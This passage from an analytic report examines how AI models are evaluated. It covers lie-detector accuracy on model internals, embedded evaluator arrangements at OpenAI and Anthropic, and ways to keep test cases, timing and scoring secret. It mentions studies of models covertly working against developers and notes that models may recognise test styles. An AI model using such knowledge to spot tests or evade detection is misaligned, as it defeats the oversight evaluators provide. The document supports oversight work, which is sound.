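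| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer | AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

In the second result, no number of queries helped an auditor that saw only answers and had nothing to compare them with. This seems to be weaker evidence against covert testing when the tester has a comparison, as the health-chatbot regulator does in its volunteers' conversations. The experiment also used small classifiers that took only five numbers as input, so its figures may not apply to a chatbot.

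White-box access might not expose a provider that ran a special, more cautious model on the real question, because that model's internals would match the question. The lie detectors were also unreliable on unfamiliar material. With maximum data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. An evaluator with deep access therefore still needs well-chosen cases.

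### Evaluators inside the laboratories

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a cooperative pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge a redacted report, though they still have to trust the evaluator's view of what was important.

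The Hugging Face investigation was more restricted. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, a concern that evaluators don't have when they test a public product.

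In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

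OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.
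- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

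These terms fall short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that assessors cannot access Slack, where employees talk to each other. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

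The pilot still gives assessors unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that a covert tester could not get. The limits on conversations with employees are a more serious weakness, because OpenAI can prepare the approved employees and discourage others from speaking. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### What an invited evaluator can still keep secret

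An evaluator who has lost the advantage of an unannounced arrival can still withhold parts of the test:

| What to withhold | How to withhold it | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Run them where the provider can't see them | The provider knows the subject, and the model may recognise the style |
| Timing | Agree on a period instead of a date | Logins and computing use may show when testing starts |
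| Scoring | Leave a sealed copy of the rules with an independent body before the test | The provider may guess the rules from the subject, and must see them later to contest the result |

Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a newer arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The same page describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark on which the secure computation took just over a minute.

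An evaluator can also use surprise when inspecting records. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports and has altered twenty of them. If the evaluator picks fifty at random and receives them immediately, the chance that at least one is altered is nearly two in three. A company that picked the fifty itself could leave out all twenty. Random selection doesn't help if the company has already removed reports from the list, so the evaluator also needs an independent way to check that the list is complete.

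Contracts can forbid a provider from keeping test cases or training on them. OpenAI says it has offered evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", but an evaluator usually can't verify that a company has deleted everything. A secure environment protects the cases better because the company never receives them in readable form.

A covert tester has neither protection, so it needs a supply of fresh cases. MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, built its AILuminate benchmark with reserve sets of prompts for this purpose, according to MINT Lab. If the health-chatbot regulator wrote 600 cases and used 60 every six months, they would last five years. But if the provider trained on the first 60, the model might learn to recognise the style of the rest.
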